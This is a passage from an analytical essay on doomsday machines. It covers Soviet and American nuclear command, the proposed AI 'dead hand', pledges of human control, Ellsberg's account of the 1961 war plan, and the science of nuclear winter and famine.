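Other errors support the same reading. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site ran a training programme during a visit by a party official without warning his superiors. Higher command centres saw what looked like a missile attack from China and cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the expected impact. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, but Podvig found no disinterested source to confirm it. No account of either incident mentions anyone issuing the preliminary command.

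These cases are reassuring about the Soviet procedure, but not about warning systems. The operators coped with false alarms partly because they distrusted their equipment. A more reliable system would produce fewer false alarms, but people might be more inclined to believe the ones that remained. Petrov is also only one example, and another officer with the same information could have reached a different conclusion.

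Russia's present policy may depend more on warning than the Soviet one did. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons when it receives reliable data about a missile attack, and a 2024 revision extends this to a mass launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that Russia partly wants to keep attackers uncertain, and notes that its geography still leaves its leaders very little time. If Russia has moved to launch on warning, a mistake like the one in 1983 would be more dangerous now.

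### American delegation and the "dead hand" proposal

The United States also feared losing its leaders, and first dealt with this through predelegation. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to consult the president, and detailed instructions followed in 1959. Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific around that time, found that senior officers had passed some of this authority further down. He says President Kennedy kept Eisenhower's arrangement.

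Predelegation left retaliation to people, but their orders could be almost as rigid as a machine. Declassified notes of a White House meeting in October 1968 show that existing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even a conventional or accidental one. President Johnson's advisers thought this was dangerous, and he approved new instructions that allowed a limited response. The Soviet procedure was more cautious in one way, because a reserve post received its authority only after the leaders had acted in a crisis.

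In 2019 two American nuclear strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in an article called *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that fast and stealthy Russian and Chinese missiles might soon leave a president too little time to recognise an attack, decide and send orders. They proposed a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack and direct American forces according to decisions the president had made in advance.

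Lowther and McGiffin's system would automate more than Perimeter does. Perimeter helps a country retaliate after nuclear explosions have removed most of the doubt about an attack, while their system would have to judge whether a warning was real, which is the stage that worries Podvig most. It would also have almost no relevant data to learn from, because nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack.

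A second objection is that the United States keeps missile submarines at sea that could retaliate days later, so it doesn't need to respond within minutes. Supporters of a dead hand can answer that submarines still need someone alive to give the order. This is a good argument for protected command posts, backup communications and a clear line of succession, but it doesn't show that a computer should interpret the first warning. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's centre for artificial intelligence, rejected the idea of a dead hand within weeks. He strongly supported military uses of AI, except in nuclear command.

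### Promises of human control

Governments have since made this exception public policy. In a working paper submitted to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 2022, France, Britain and the United States promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons (cited in Chernavskikh and Palayer, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, 2025). In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, War on the Rocks). Russia was not a party to either statement.

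The 2022 promise covers more than the 2024 one because the three Western governments also promised to keep humans involved in the actions that inform a decision, which would include assessing a warning. The statement by Biden and Xi would allow a president to order a launch based on a computer's assessment of a warning. Joshua Keating, a journalist at Vox, raised this problem on the Lawfare podcast when he asked what a human in the loop means "if the human is getting all their information from AI".

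New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the agreement between Biden and Xi "low-hanging fruit", because leaders are unlikely to want to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon also says its policy keeps humans involved in that decision, according to Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. But the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* expects nuclear command systems to start using artificial intelligence over the next decade. An officer or official can still cite these promises against a proposal like Lowther and McGiffin's, but other countries have no obvious way to check that anyone is keeping them.

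### Poseidon and the three properties

Journalists often call another Russian weapon, Poseidon, a doomsday weapon. Vladimir Putin announced the nuclear-powered torpedo, which carries a nuclear warhead, in 2018. In 2015 Russian television had shown, apparently by accident, a document describing its purpose as contaminating an enemy's coast so badly that nobody could use the area for a long time. Early reports put the warhead's yield at up to 100 megatons, while later Russian reports put it at about two. In October 2025 Putin announced a successful test under nuclear power.

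Poseidon has none of the three properties of a doomsday machine. It could devastate a coastal region, but there is no public evidence that even the larger warhead would kill people everywhere. It still has to reach its target, though its reactor lets it cross an ocean. It may steer itself, but no published account indicates that it would launch without a human order. It appeals to Russia mainly because it would be hard to stop, which makes it an unusual way to deliver a bomb.

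Of the three properties, Perimeter has only the trigger, and only partly. Machines detect the explosions, carry the order and launch some of the missiles, but on the available evidence people still give the preliminary command and the launch order. Even in Khalin's automatic mode, leaders would first have to switch it on. Perimeter's own rockets carry no warheads, and the missiles they command must fly to their targets. If Russia dismantled Perimeter, its weapons could kill as many people as before, and the only change would be that they were less likely to be launched after an attack had killed Russia's leaders.

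## In what sense is the existing arsenal a doomsday machine?

Daniel Ellsberg calls the missiles, bombers and submarines themselves a "doomsday machine", whether or not a system like Perimeter would launch them. No government built a bomb as large as Sundial, but the superpowers spread even more explosive energy over thousands of separate weapons. A popular film about Sundial concludes that humanity built a doomsday machine even though it rejected a single doomsday bomb.

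Senator McMahon defended the Super with similar reasoning: if many weapons together would do the same harm as one enormous weapon, it makes little moral difference which a government uses. It is harder to establish that the harm would be the same, because the harm from thousands of ordinary warheads depends on where and how governments use them.

### The 1961 war plan

Ellsberg's argument starts in the spring of 1961, when he was a consultant to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. He had drafted a question that the White House sent in President Kennedy's name to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The question was how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the Chiefs carried out their plans for general nuclear war. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) recalls that he expected them to have no answer and hoped their embarrassment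 would help the secretary of defense change the plans. They replied within about a week with a graph that started at 275 million deaths in the first hours and rose to 325 million after six months.

Ellsberg then asked about the rest of the world. The Joint Chiefs added about 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries nearby, such as Finland, Austria, India and Japan. They estimated that fallout could kill perhaps 100 million more in Western Europe, depending on the wind. Ellsberg puts the total at roughly 600 million, a fifth of the people then alive. That total includes only the victims of American attacks, because he hadn't asked about Soviet retaliation.

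These figures come from Ellsberg's memory. He copied many nuclear documents in 1969 and gave them to his brother to hide, but a flood washed them away, according to *‘The Doomsday Machine’*, Perkovich's 2018 review of Ellsberg's book. A declassified Joint Chiefs report from June 1961 gives lower numbers. It estimates that the full American force would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, as quoted in Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The total, 212 million, is well below even the starting point of Ellsberg's graph, so delayed deaths can't explain the gap. The Joint Chiefs may have used different assumptions for the two answers. On either set of figures, they expected to kill hundreds of millions of people, but they expected most of humanity to survive.

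The plan was also rigid. Whether the United States struck first, tried to forestall an imminent Soviet attack, or retaliated after one, it would attack the same list of cities and military sites as quickly as possible and hold nothing in reserve. It would attack China even if China had no part in the war. President Eisenhower had insisted that there be no other plan for fighting the Soviet Union. This helps to explain why Ellsberg saw the forces as a single machine, since the plan gave a president no option to order a smaller attack.

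### Fire and smoke

A plan to kill a fifth of humanity falls far short of a doomsday machine. Edward Teller told Ellsberg in 1982 that hydrogen bombs could not possibly kill "more than a quarter of the earth's population". Ellsberg argues in *Omnicide*, an extract from his book *The Doomsday Machine*, that both Teller and the Joint Chiefs were wrong.

Lynn Eden, a scholar at Stanford, found that American planners had always left fire out of their damage estimates because it is harder to predict than blast or fallout. Ellsberg believes that including it would have roughly doubled the 1961 estimate of deaths, to a billion or more. The planners also missed a possible worldwide effect of fire. In 1983 a group of scientists that included the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could darken and chill much of the planet.

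Ellsberg laid out his conclusion most fully in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (2018). It has three steps:

1. The United States and Russia have prepared to fire thousands of warheads at each other, and many would hit cities or military sites close to them.
2. Smoke from a few hundred warheads on cities would block about 70 per cent of sunlight and destroy harvests around the world.
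3. The world's food stocks would last about 60 days, so nearly everyone would starve, including people in countries that no bomb had hit.

Ellsberg therefore writes that "the United States and Russia each have an actual Doomsday Machine". But he concedes that it probably wouldn't kill everyone. In the interview he guessed that about 1 per cent of people, or about 80 million today, might survive, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, by eating fish and shellfish. An arsenal with this effect would be a doomsday machine in the broad sense of a weapon that kills nearly everyone, but not an extinction weapon like Kahn's imaginary device. Ellsberg also calls the arsenal "omnicidal", which goes further than his own estimate because the word means killing everyone.

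The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Ellsberg's knowledge of war plans can't support. He told Wiblin and Harris that he was an economist, had no personal view of the climate science, and relied on specialists. He also accepted that it was uncertain how much smoke would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years.

Others saw the arsenals this way before Ellsberg. In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) warned of human extinction a year before the smoke calculations appeared. He found it remarkable that hundreds of millions of people acknowledged an "immediate, unremitting threat" to their existence but did nothing about it. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) reports that some policymakers dismissed such warnings as alarmist or irrelevant. Sagan agreed that predictions of an apocalypse need better evidence than other claims,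 but thought the new calculations provided it. In *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983), an article for the Sunday magazine *Parade*, he called human extinction "a real possibility".

Sagan wrote, "We have, by slow and imperceptible steps, been constructing a Doomsday Machine," and added that until recently nobody had noticed. Every American and Soviet leader since 1945 had made decisions about nuclear war without knowing what the smoke might do to the climate. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union keeps its machine secret from the United States. If Sagan was right, neither country knew that the real arsenal was a doomsday machine, so its worldwide effects can't have deterred anyone before the 1980s.

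### Counting megatons

Adding up the energy is one way to test the comparison with a single giant bomb. A typical American warhead yields about 0.2 megatons. The first three rows of this table multiply that figure by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's warhead counts for January 2026, and the fourth uses Sagan's estimate for 1983.

| | Warheads | Total megatons |
|---|---|---|
| All warheads, including retired ones | 12,187 | about 2,400 |
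| Military stockpiles | 9,745 | about 1,950 |
| Deployed warheads | 4,012 | about 800 |
| American and Soviet long-range weapons, 1983 | about 18,000 | about 10,000 |
| Sundial | 1 | 10,000 |

Measured by total yield, the superpowers' arsenals in 1983 were equivalent to one Sundial. The superpowers have since dismantled most of those weapons, and all the warheads in the world now add up to about a quarter of a Sundial. But total yield is a poor guide to the harm and can either overstate or understate it.

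Comparing total yield can make the arsenal look weaker than it is. By the cube-root rule for blast, 12,000 separate explosions of 0.2 megatons would cover almost nine times the area of one 10,000-megaton explosion, with a quarter of the energy. The rule becomes unreliable for a bomb as large as Sundial, so this comparison is rough.

Where the bombs explode may matter even more. The United States and the Soviet Union exploded hundreds of megatons in atmospheric tests before the 1963 test ban treaty, and nobody detected an effect on the climate. Sagan explains that they spread the tests over many years and held them over desert, coral atolls and tundra, where the explosions set no fires. But he and his colleagues calculated that 100 megatons, divided among 1,000 explosions over cities, could bring cold and darkness almost as severe as those after a 5,000-megaton war.

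Sagan therefore thought that the number of warheads was a better index of the danger to the climate than their total yield. He put the threshold for a catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, and estimated that the United States had crossed it around 1953 and the Soviet Union around 1966. Today's military stockpiles contain about 5 to 20 times that many. This ratio is much more alarming than the figure of a quarter of a Sundial, but it depends on the 1983 calculations and on the larger warheads of that time.

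Adding up the whole arsenal can also exaggerate the danger. Governments have retired about 2,400 of the warheads in the total. In a war, some of the others would fail, and the enemy would destroy some before launch. Many would explode far from anything that burns easily, or over places that another warhead had already hit. According to Unredacted, the 1961 planners assigned more than one weapon to some targets to be nearly certain of destroying them. A second explosion over a burned-out city would add little smoke.

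The danger from fallout depends on the size of each explosion as well as the total yield. Debris from very large explosions rises into the stratosphere and takes about a year to come down, by which time most of its radioactivity has decayed. Smaller explosions leave more of their debris at lower altitudes, and it falls while it is still dangerous.

Nor would an exact match in megatons settle the question, since Sundial itself may not have been a doomsday machine.

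### An attack that punishes the attacker

Unlike a buried doomsday bomb, existing weapons depend on where they explode, but their smoke could travel much further than the missiles did and reach the country that fired them. Sagan argued that a large first strike would be national suicide even if the other side "does not lift a finger to retaliate". The climate scientists Alan Robock and Brian Toon called this "self-assured destruction", a term the physicist Max Tegmark repeats in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015). Ellsberg thought most people in the attacking country would starve within a year even without retaliation, which would only kill them slightly sooner.

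If this is right, it partly solves the credibility problem with nuclear threats. Nobody would have to decide, after an attack, whether to kill millions of people in revenge. The punishment would follow from the attack itself, and no appeal or bargain could stop it. In this respect the arsenal would resemble Kahn's machine, except that the attacker's own weapons would cause the destruction.

But the smoke would harm the attacker only after a very large attack. Sagan accepted that a country could destroy 10 or 20 cities and remain well below the threshold, and an invasion with conventional weapons would produce no nuclear smoke. In Kahn's terms, the effect might help deter attacks in some Type I situations but would not deter an invasion of Western Europe. The smoke would also give the victim of a large attack less reason to retaliate, since burning more cities would worsen the famine for its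 own survivors.

Sagan foresaw that a government might try to exploit nuclear winter by moving its missiles close to cities and forests, so that an attack on them would be sure to start enough fires to cause one. That would be much closer to a true doomsday machine, triggered by the enemy's attack. He thought governments would probably reject the idea because it would make war more likely or more dangerous.

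### Many people on the trigger

Kahn's computer would have gone from peace to the end of the world in one step. A nuclear war with existing weapons would require officers to judge a warning, leaders to give an order, and crews to carry it out. Even with Perimeter, Russia appears to leave the main decisions to people.

These extra people make a launch less likely if they must all agree to it, but more likely if each can act alone. Ellsberg, who compared the American system to a "giant thermonuclear mousetrap on a hair trigger", thought in 1961 that it was too close to the second arrangement. Predelegation let more than one level of commanders act alone if they lost contact with their superiors in a crisis, and the communication links from Washington to Hawaii, and from Hawaii to the western Pacific, each failed about once a day.

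If Kahn was right that a device with very few buttons would have fewer accidents, the existing arsenal may be more prone to accidents than a doomsday machine, even if each accident would be less likely to kill everyone.

In 2018, Ellsberg was still worried about false alarms. He told Wiblin and Harris about a night in 1979 when Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was reaching for the telephone to tell President Carter that a Soviet attack was on the way. Ellsberg thought that advisers would have told the president to launch the land-based missiles or lose them, and that nobody would have added that launching them would make no difference to the country's fate if the attack was real.

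Unlike Kahn's device, though, an arsenal is controlled by people who can stop partway through a war. A government could fire one weapon and then negotiate, or a crew could refuse an order. Ellsberg considered a limited war between the United States and Russia very unlikely, because each side would expect the other to escalate and both might lose touch with their own forces. Perkovich notes that nobody has tested whether a nuclear war could stay limited. Even a small chance of stopping would matter a great deal, since Kahn's machine offers none.

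Governments can also make an arsenal less dangerous gradually, and they have already dismantled most of the warheads they had in the 1980s. If there is a threshold for a climate catastrophe, further cuts could eventually bring the world's arsenals below it. Sagan argued that below such a threshold, no combination of computer faults, carelessness and "madness in high office" could cause nuclear winter.

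### Dismantling the machine without disarming

Ellsberg wanted the United States to dismantle its doomsday machine but keep some nuclear weapons. He told Wiblin and Harris that he would take four steps as president:

- give up launch on warning;
- scrap land-based long-range missiles, which a president might feel pressure to fire before an enemy destroyed them;
- promise never to use nuclear weapons first;
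- remove the part of the submarine force that threatens Russia's land-based missiles.

He thought these steps would make the United States safer even if Russia didn't copy them. He also wanted to reduce the number of warheads, though "not to zero". He feared that if the United States disarmed completely while Russia kept some weapons, Russia might take reckless risks that led to war. He hoped the world would eventually be free of nuclear weapons, but doubted that countries would give them up while they still feared invasion.

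In Hertsgaard's interview for *The Nation*, *The Secret Daniel Ellsberg Really Worries About*, Ellsberg said that in 2016 Barack Obama had considered scrapping the land-based missiles and renouncing first use. Ellsberg blamed the "military-industrial complex" for Obama's retreat and argued that profits, jobs and votes kept the doomsday machine in place.

Most of Ellsberg's steps would make a launch less likely without making it less deadly. He believed that a single submarine could cause nuclear winter. If so, a country that scrapped its land-based missiles but kept its submarine fleet would still have a doomsday machine with a slower trigger. Only deep cuts in warheads would make a launch less deadly.

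Tegmark argues that it is unethical for any country to have more than 200 nuclear weapons, for two reasons. First, additional weapons add hardly any deterrence. He asks readers to imagine their country's 200 largest cities suddenly destroyed, and he points out that weapons on submarines are almost immune to a surprise attack. Second, 200 weapons are already at or above the level that could cause a catastrophic cold spell, so having more endangers humanity for no good reason. He wants people to stigmatise the modernisation of nuclear weapons as they have stigmatised smoking.

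Five countries have military stockpiles above Tegmark's limit: Russia, the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom. If each cut its stockpile to 200 warheads and the other four nuclear-armed countries kept theirs unchanged, the world would have 1,510 usable warheads, about 85 per cent fewer than now. That total is still within Sagan's danger range of 500 to 2,000, and Tegmark's second reason implies that even one country's 200 warheads might cause a catastrophe. His limit makes more sense as a way to remove needless danger than as a guarantee of safety. His two reasons also conflict, because the threat of burning cities is what makes 200 warheads such a strong deterrent, and those fires would be the main source of the smoke.

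Sagan wanted to reduce the world's arsenals to below the threshold, which in 1983 meant cutting them by more than 90 per cent. In *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War* (Sagan, 1986), he argued that the two superpowers could shrink their arsenals by a factor of 10 to 100 and still retaliate with devastating force. They had about 20,000 long-range warheads between them, so this would have left 200 to 2,000.

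Some critics thought the science was politically motivated. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) accused promoters of the idea of using it to support a nuclear freeze, unilateral disarmament and drastic cuts by both sides. Sagan did support such cuts, but his political aims don't show whether the smoke calculations were right.

### The case for keeping larger arsenals

Some deterrence theorists reply that smaller arsenals may be less stable. Secretly keeping 100 extra warheads gains a country little if both sides are supposed to have 4,000, but if both are supposed to have 200, it makes that country's arsenal 50% larger than its rival's. A surprise attack would also have fewer weapons to destroy. Sagan accepted part of this argument. He wrote that if arsenals were small enough, one side could destroy almost all of the other's missile silos without risking a climate catastrophe. He proposed that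 both countries keep retaliatory forces that no first strike could destroy, and even help each other build them.

China's history partly supports both sides. When Ellsberg spoke to Hertsgaard, China had about 300 weapons and a policy of never using them first, and he hoped China might lead other countries towards restraint. Its small arsenal had apparently been enough to deter countries with much larger ones. But China has since roughly doubled its stockpile, which suggests its leaders no longer think 300 is enough.

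A second reply is that fear of global effects may prevent war. Sagan thought that leaders who understood nuclear winter would be less likely to order a large first strike. Cutting arsenals below the threshold would remove that fear. But this is also the argument for Kahn's Doomsday Machine, and the same objection applies. Large arsenals would have to make war many times less likely just to make up for the extra deaths if deterrence failed.

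Leaders also have to know about the danger before it can restrain them. *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023) finds that the consequences of using nuclear weapons have remained incidental to nuclear policy in the four decades since scientists raised the prospect of nuclear winter. Perkovich writes that practically no officials or experts in the United States, Russia or China take nuclear winter into account in policy debates. The fear apparently had some influence in the 1980s. According to Tegmark, both Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev named the research as a major reason for the deep cuts they began. In that case, the fear led them to reduce their arsenals rather than rely on the fear that large ones inspired.

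Some people also worry that discussing the climatic effects of nuclear war weakens deterrence, because an adversary may conclude that an ethical government would hesitate to retaliate. Vega (2023) calls this misleading, since deterrence is supposed to make the world safer and denying these effects makes it more dangerous. The worry is partly justified, because a threat of massive retaliation is less believable from a government that admits its own people would starve. But keeping quiet wouldn't help much, because the adversary can read the same research.

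Governments could also try to reduce the danger by changing their weapons while keeping large numbers of them. Sagan expected calls for smaller, more accurate warheads that would start fewer fires. He agreed that a world with only such weapons would be much safer for the climate, but he feared that they would be ideal for a first strike because an attacker would no longer expect to suffer from the smoke.

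Ellsberg accepted that nuclear threats had sometimes worked. His example was West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany, surrounded by Soviet forces. He told Wiblin and Harris that the city stayed in Western hands only because the United States threatened a war that could have destroyed much of the world. Soviet leaders couldn't be sure whether an American president would carry out the threat. This is good evidence that a doubtful threat can protect something valuable, as Szilard had predicted in 1950. But it doesn't show that the Soviet Union would have been bolder if faced with 200 warheads rather than the more than 3,000 in the 1961 plan.

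## What could smoke from burning cities do to the climate and to food?

Nuclear explosions over cities would start fires, and hot air would carry some of the soot into the stratosphere, the dry, stable layer of the atmosphere that begins 7 to 20 kilometres up, depending on latitude. No rain falls there to wash the soot out, so it could stay for years, absorbing sunlight and leaving the ground below dark and cold. Harvests would fail, and people would starve unless somebody made up the shortfall. Ellsberg relied on specialists for this account. They largely agree about what soot would do in the stratosphere, but disagree about how much would get there.

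### Winter, autumn and winter again

For most of the Cold War, nobody knew that smoke from burning cities could change the climate. In 1958 Robert Cutler, an adviser to President Eisenhower, wrote in a memo that the effects of a nuclear war on weather and crops were incalculable and that "life on the planet might be extinguished". Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) quote the memo in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* and note that the studies of that period dealt with fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer.

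The chemists John Birks and Paul Crutzen were the first to discover that smoke could affect the whole climate, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the study that made the idea famous, known as TTAPS after their initials. They concluded that smoke from an American-Soviet war could drastically cool large parts of the Earth for months. The study set off what the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) calls a fierce debate. In many of their scenarios, temperatures on land fell to between −15 and −25°C. But their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it left out the winds that carry warmth from the oceans to the land.

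Other scientists soon added winds and oceans to the models. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found a much milder cooling, which people began to call "nuclear autumn". Even milder cooling can destroy a harvest if it comes in July. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) recounts that large government-funded studies in those years also weakened the most extreme predictions of freezing, but still found that a superpower war would have catastrophic global effects. Edward Teller, by then the theory's best-known critic, didn't deny that the climate might cool, but argued that there were too many uncertainties to know.

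Interest in nuclear winter faded when the Cold War ended. In 2007 several of the original scientists returned to the subject with modern climate models, partly because India and Pakistan had growing arsenals. They found that a war between those two countries could do serious harm by cooling the whole Earth, though it would not cause a full nuclear winter. They also found that the United States and Russia could still cause one, even though both had dismantled most of their Cold War weapons.

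### An official review

In its defence authorisation act for 2021, the US Congress asked for a new assessment of the environmental effects of nuclear war other than fallout. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, appointed a committee of 15 experts. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, paid for the work. The committee published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The committee reviewed existing research and ran no models of its own.

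The committee proposed four scenarios for future researchers to model:

| Scenario | Nuclear explosions | In or next to cities |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 |
| United States and China | 400 | 180 |
| India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 |
| A single explosion to show resolve | 1 | 0 |

The committee didn't say how likely any of these wars was, and it warned that the real number of explosions could be more than double or less than half its figures. It also left out a three-way war between the United States, Russia and China.

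The wars in this table are much smaller than those that scientists studied in the Cold War. In 1985 the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, considered a war with 25,100 explosions and assumed that about 7,000 of them, or 28 per cent, would be on urban targets. The 2025 committee's largest war has 400 explosions on urban targets. Its total yield is about 815 megatons, about a tenth of the 8,500 in the earlier study.

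The committee criticised some previous researchers for assuming that a country would use its entire arsenal, and considered it more plausible that a country would use about half. But according to the National Academies' own account, the major studies of 1975, 1985 and 2019 had already assumed half.

The committee called scientists' ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust". It had substantially less confidence in their understanding of how governments would use the weapons, how cities would burn, how ecosystems would respond to sudden cold, and how societies would cope. It added that the uncertainties accumulate with each step, so a forecast of famine deaths is much less certain than a forecast of the temperature for a given amount of soot.

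### Fuel and fire

Only two nuclear weapons have ever hit cities, and the fires they caused were very different. The Hiroshima bomb caused a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw air in from all sides. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful but burned only about a quarter as much area. The National Academies committee mentions possible reasons, including less fuel, gaps that fire couldn't cross, and hills that shielded parts of the city from the heat.

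Nobody can say with much confidence which of these a modern city would resemble. Researchers know roughly how much there is to burn in a forest, but they have poor data on cities, suburbs and industrial areas, which also vary greatly around the world. Building materials have changed since 1945. A nuclear blast can blow out flames, but it can also start new fires in the wreckage, and scientists don't have a good understanding of how collapsed buildings burn compared with standing ones. A second explosion nearby would make the fires even harder to predict.

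The amount of soot is even less certain than the area burned, because it also depends on what burns and how hot the fire is. Most of the research uses two estimates, 5 teragrams (5 million metric tons) of soot for a war between India and Pakistan and 150 teragrams for one between the United States and Russia. Researchers calculated these from assumed targets and estimates of the fuel there, without simulating the burning cities, and then put the soot into a climate model.

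### How much soot would rise?

In the theory, the effect on climate depends more on how high the soot rises than on almost anything else. Rain removes most soot from the lower atmosphere within about a week, before it can change the climate much.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos challenged the 5-teragram case on this point. They took the same imaginary war, in which India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, and simulated the fires and rising smoke instead of assuming the result. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 teragrams of soot, but the vast majority of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where weather could remove it. They found little global cooling and no nuclear winter. When they instead put 5 teragrams of soot directly into the upper atmosphere, they got cooling similar to what Robock and others had reported in 2007. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly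 about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had simulated the wrong kind of fire. They said the team had modelled an area in and around Atlanta with far less to burn than a crowded Indian or Pakistani city centre, and had stopped the simulation after 40 minutes, before much of the fuel had burned. The Los Alamos team stood by its conclusion.

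Later simulations partly support Robock and Toon, at least on fuel. Benjamin Wagman and colleagues, then at Livermore, found in 2020 that weak fires sent smoke up only 2 to 4 kilometres and had a negligible effect on the climate. Intense fires put much more smoke into the upper atmosphere and so affected the climate more. Moisture also matters, because water vapour releases heat as it condenses in the plume, which can lift the smoke several kilometres higher. In one set of simulations, halving the moisture in the air greatly reduced the plume's height. Strong wind also keeps the plume lower.

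The same bombs could produce far more high-altitude soot in a country with dense, flammable cities than in one with spread-out suburbs. Reisner's result is good evidence that the 5-teragram figure isn't inevitable, but it's weak evidence about cities that hold much more fuel.

Ross sees the dispute as partly institutional. Critics of the nuclear winter theory have tended to work at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from spending on nuclear weapons, while its supporters have worked at universities and civilian agencies. Ross accepts that neither side is politically neutral and that the laboratories' criticisms aren't always dubious, but complains that the laboratories' scientists don't collaborate with civilian colleagues. One exception to the pattern is Wagman's study, which came from a weapons laboratory and which Robock and colleagues now cite among the work that agrees with their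 own.

### A test in the Australian bush

The best measurements come from wildfires. In the southern summer of 2019–2020, Australian bushfires were intense enough to create their own thunderclouds, which carried smoke into the stratosphere. Sunlight then warmed the dark smoke and lifted it further. Satellites tracked it as it rose from about 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March, and some reached 35. This *self-lofting* is an essential part of the nuclear winter theory, and the satellite observations showed that it happens in the real atmosphere, not only in computer models.

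The National Academies committee used these fires to estimate what share of smoke reaches the stratosphere. It calculated that the fires produced about 7.5 teragrams of fine particles. Three research teams had estimated the amount in the stratosphere at 0.4, 0.9 and 2.1 teragrams. Allowing for the errors in all these figures, the committee put the average share at 28 per cent, plus or minus 27.

This range, from almost nothing to more than half, is too wide to settle the argument between Reisner and Robock. Even the average is not very reliable. Dividing the committee's central estimates, 1.1 teragrams by 7.5, gives only about 15 per cent. The average is higher because it was taken over many simulated ratios, some of them very large because the simulated amount of smoke at ground level happened to be small. On the other hand, many of the Australian fires never created a thundercloud, and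 the committee thought the share would probably be higher for the most intense week.

The bushfire smoke also differed from the soot in the models. Only about 2 to 2.5 per cent of it was black carbon, the part that absorbs sunlight most strongly, and nearly all the rest was organic material. The fires therefore put perhaps 0.03 teragrams of black carbon into the stratosphere, less than a hundredth of the amount in the 5-teragram case. Some nuclear war simulations assume that all the smoke is black carbon, which rises very fast and very high and lasts longer. Burning cities might well produce blacker smoke than burning eucalyptus, but the committee concluded that nobody knows the composition of smoke from burning cities.

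### Years of dim light

Volcanoes provide a long record of what happens to particles that reach the stratosphere. After a large tropical eruption, the amount of particles there falls by nearly two-thirds about every two years, so an eruption that multiplies the normal amount by ten affects the atmosphere for several times that long. Particles from eruptions nearer the poles usually fall out sooner. Scientists have measured the cooling these particles cause many times and can trace it in climate records from before satellites.

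Soot should last longer than volcanic particles, because sunlight keeps lifting it. How much longer depends on its composition. In the main climate model used in this research, air leaves many parts of the stratosphere faster than it does in reality, which would make the model underestimate how long smoke stays up. Assuming that the soot is pure black carbon has the opposite effect. No one has shown which error is larger.

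Different models give similar results for a given amount of soot. In 2007 Robock's group found that 5 teragrams would cool the Earth's surface by about 1.25°C on average. With 150 teragrams, the surface would cool by 7 to 8°C and still be about 4°C colder than normal after ten years. At the depth of the last ice age, 18,000 years ago, the Earth was about 5°C colder than it is now, and that cooling took thousands of years.

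In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated the 150-teragram case with a more detailed model that let soot particles grow and change. The particles fell out sooner than in the 2007 simulation, but the cooling in the first few years was greater. Summer temperatures stayed below freezing across much of the northern hemisphere. It is reassuring about the physics that two models that differed in many ways gave similar results. But both simulations assumed 150 teragrams of soot, so their agreement is no evidence that a war would put that much into the stratosphere.

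Cooling would also vary widely around the average. Land cools faster than the oceans, so the middle of a continent would suffer more than a coast. Rainfall would change within two weeks, and the oceans could stay cold for decades after the smoke had gone. The National Academies committee found that research on the oceans relied on a single climate model and recommended that several groups run the same scenarios and compare their results, as climate scientists routinely do for global warming.

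### From cold to famine

Food production is very sensitive to small cooling. In 2020, Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues studied the 5-teragram case with several crop models and found that world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans would fall by about 12 per cent in the first year. According to Robock and colleagues, this is much worse than any natural variation on record.

In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others combined climate simulations with models of crops, fisheries and livestock to estimate how many people would be left without food. The last column of the table gives their estimates for the end of the second year. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan, and the last is between the United States and Russia.

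| Soot (teragrams) | Weapons used on cities | People without food |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 5.3 billion |

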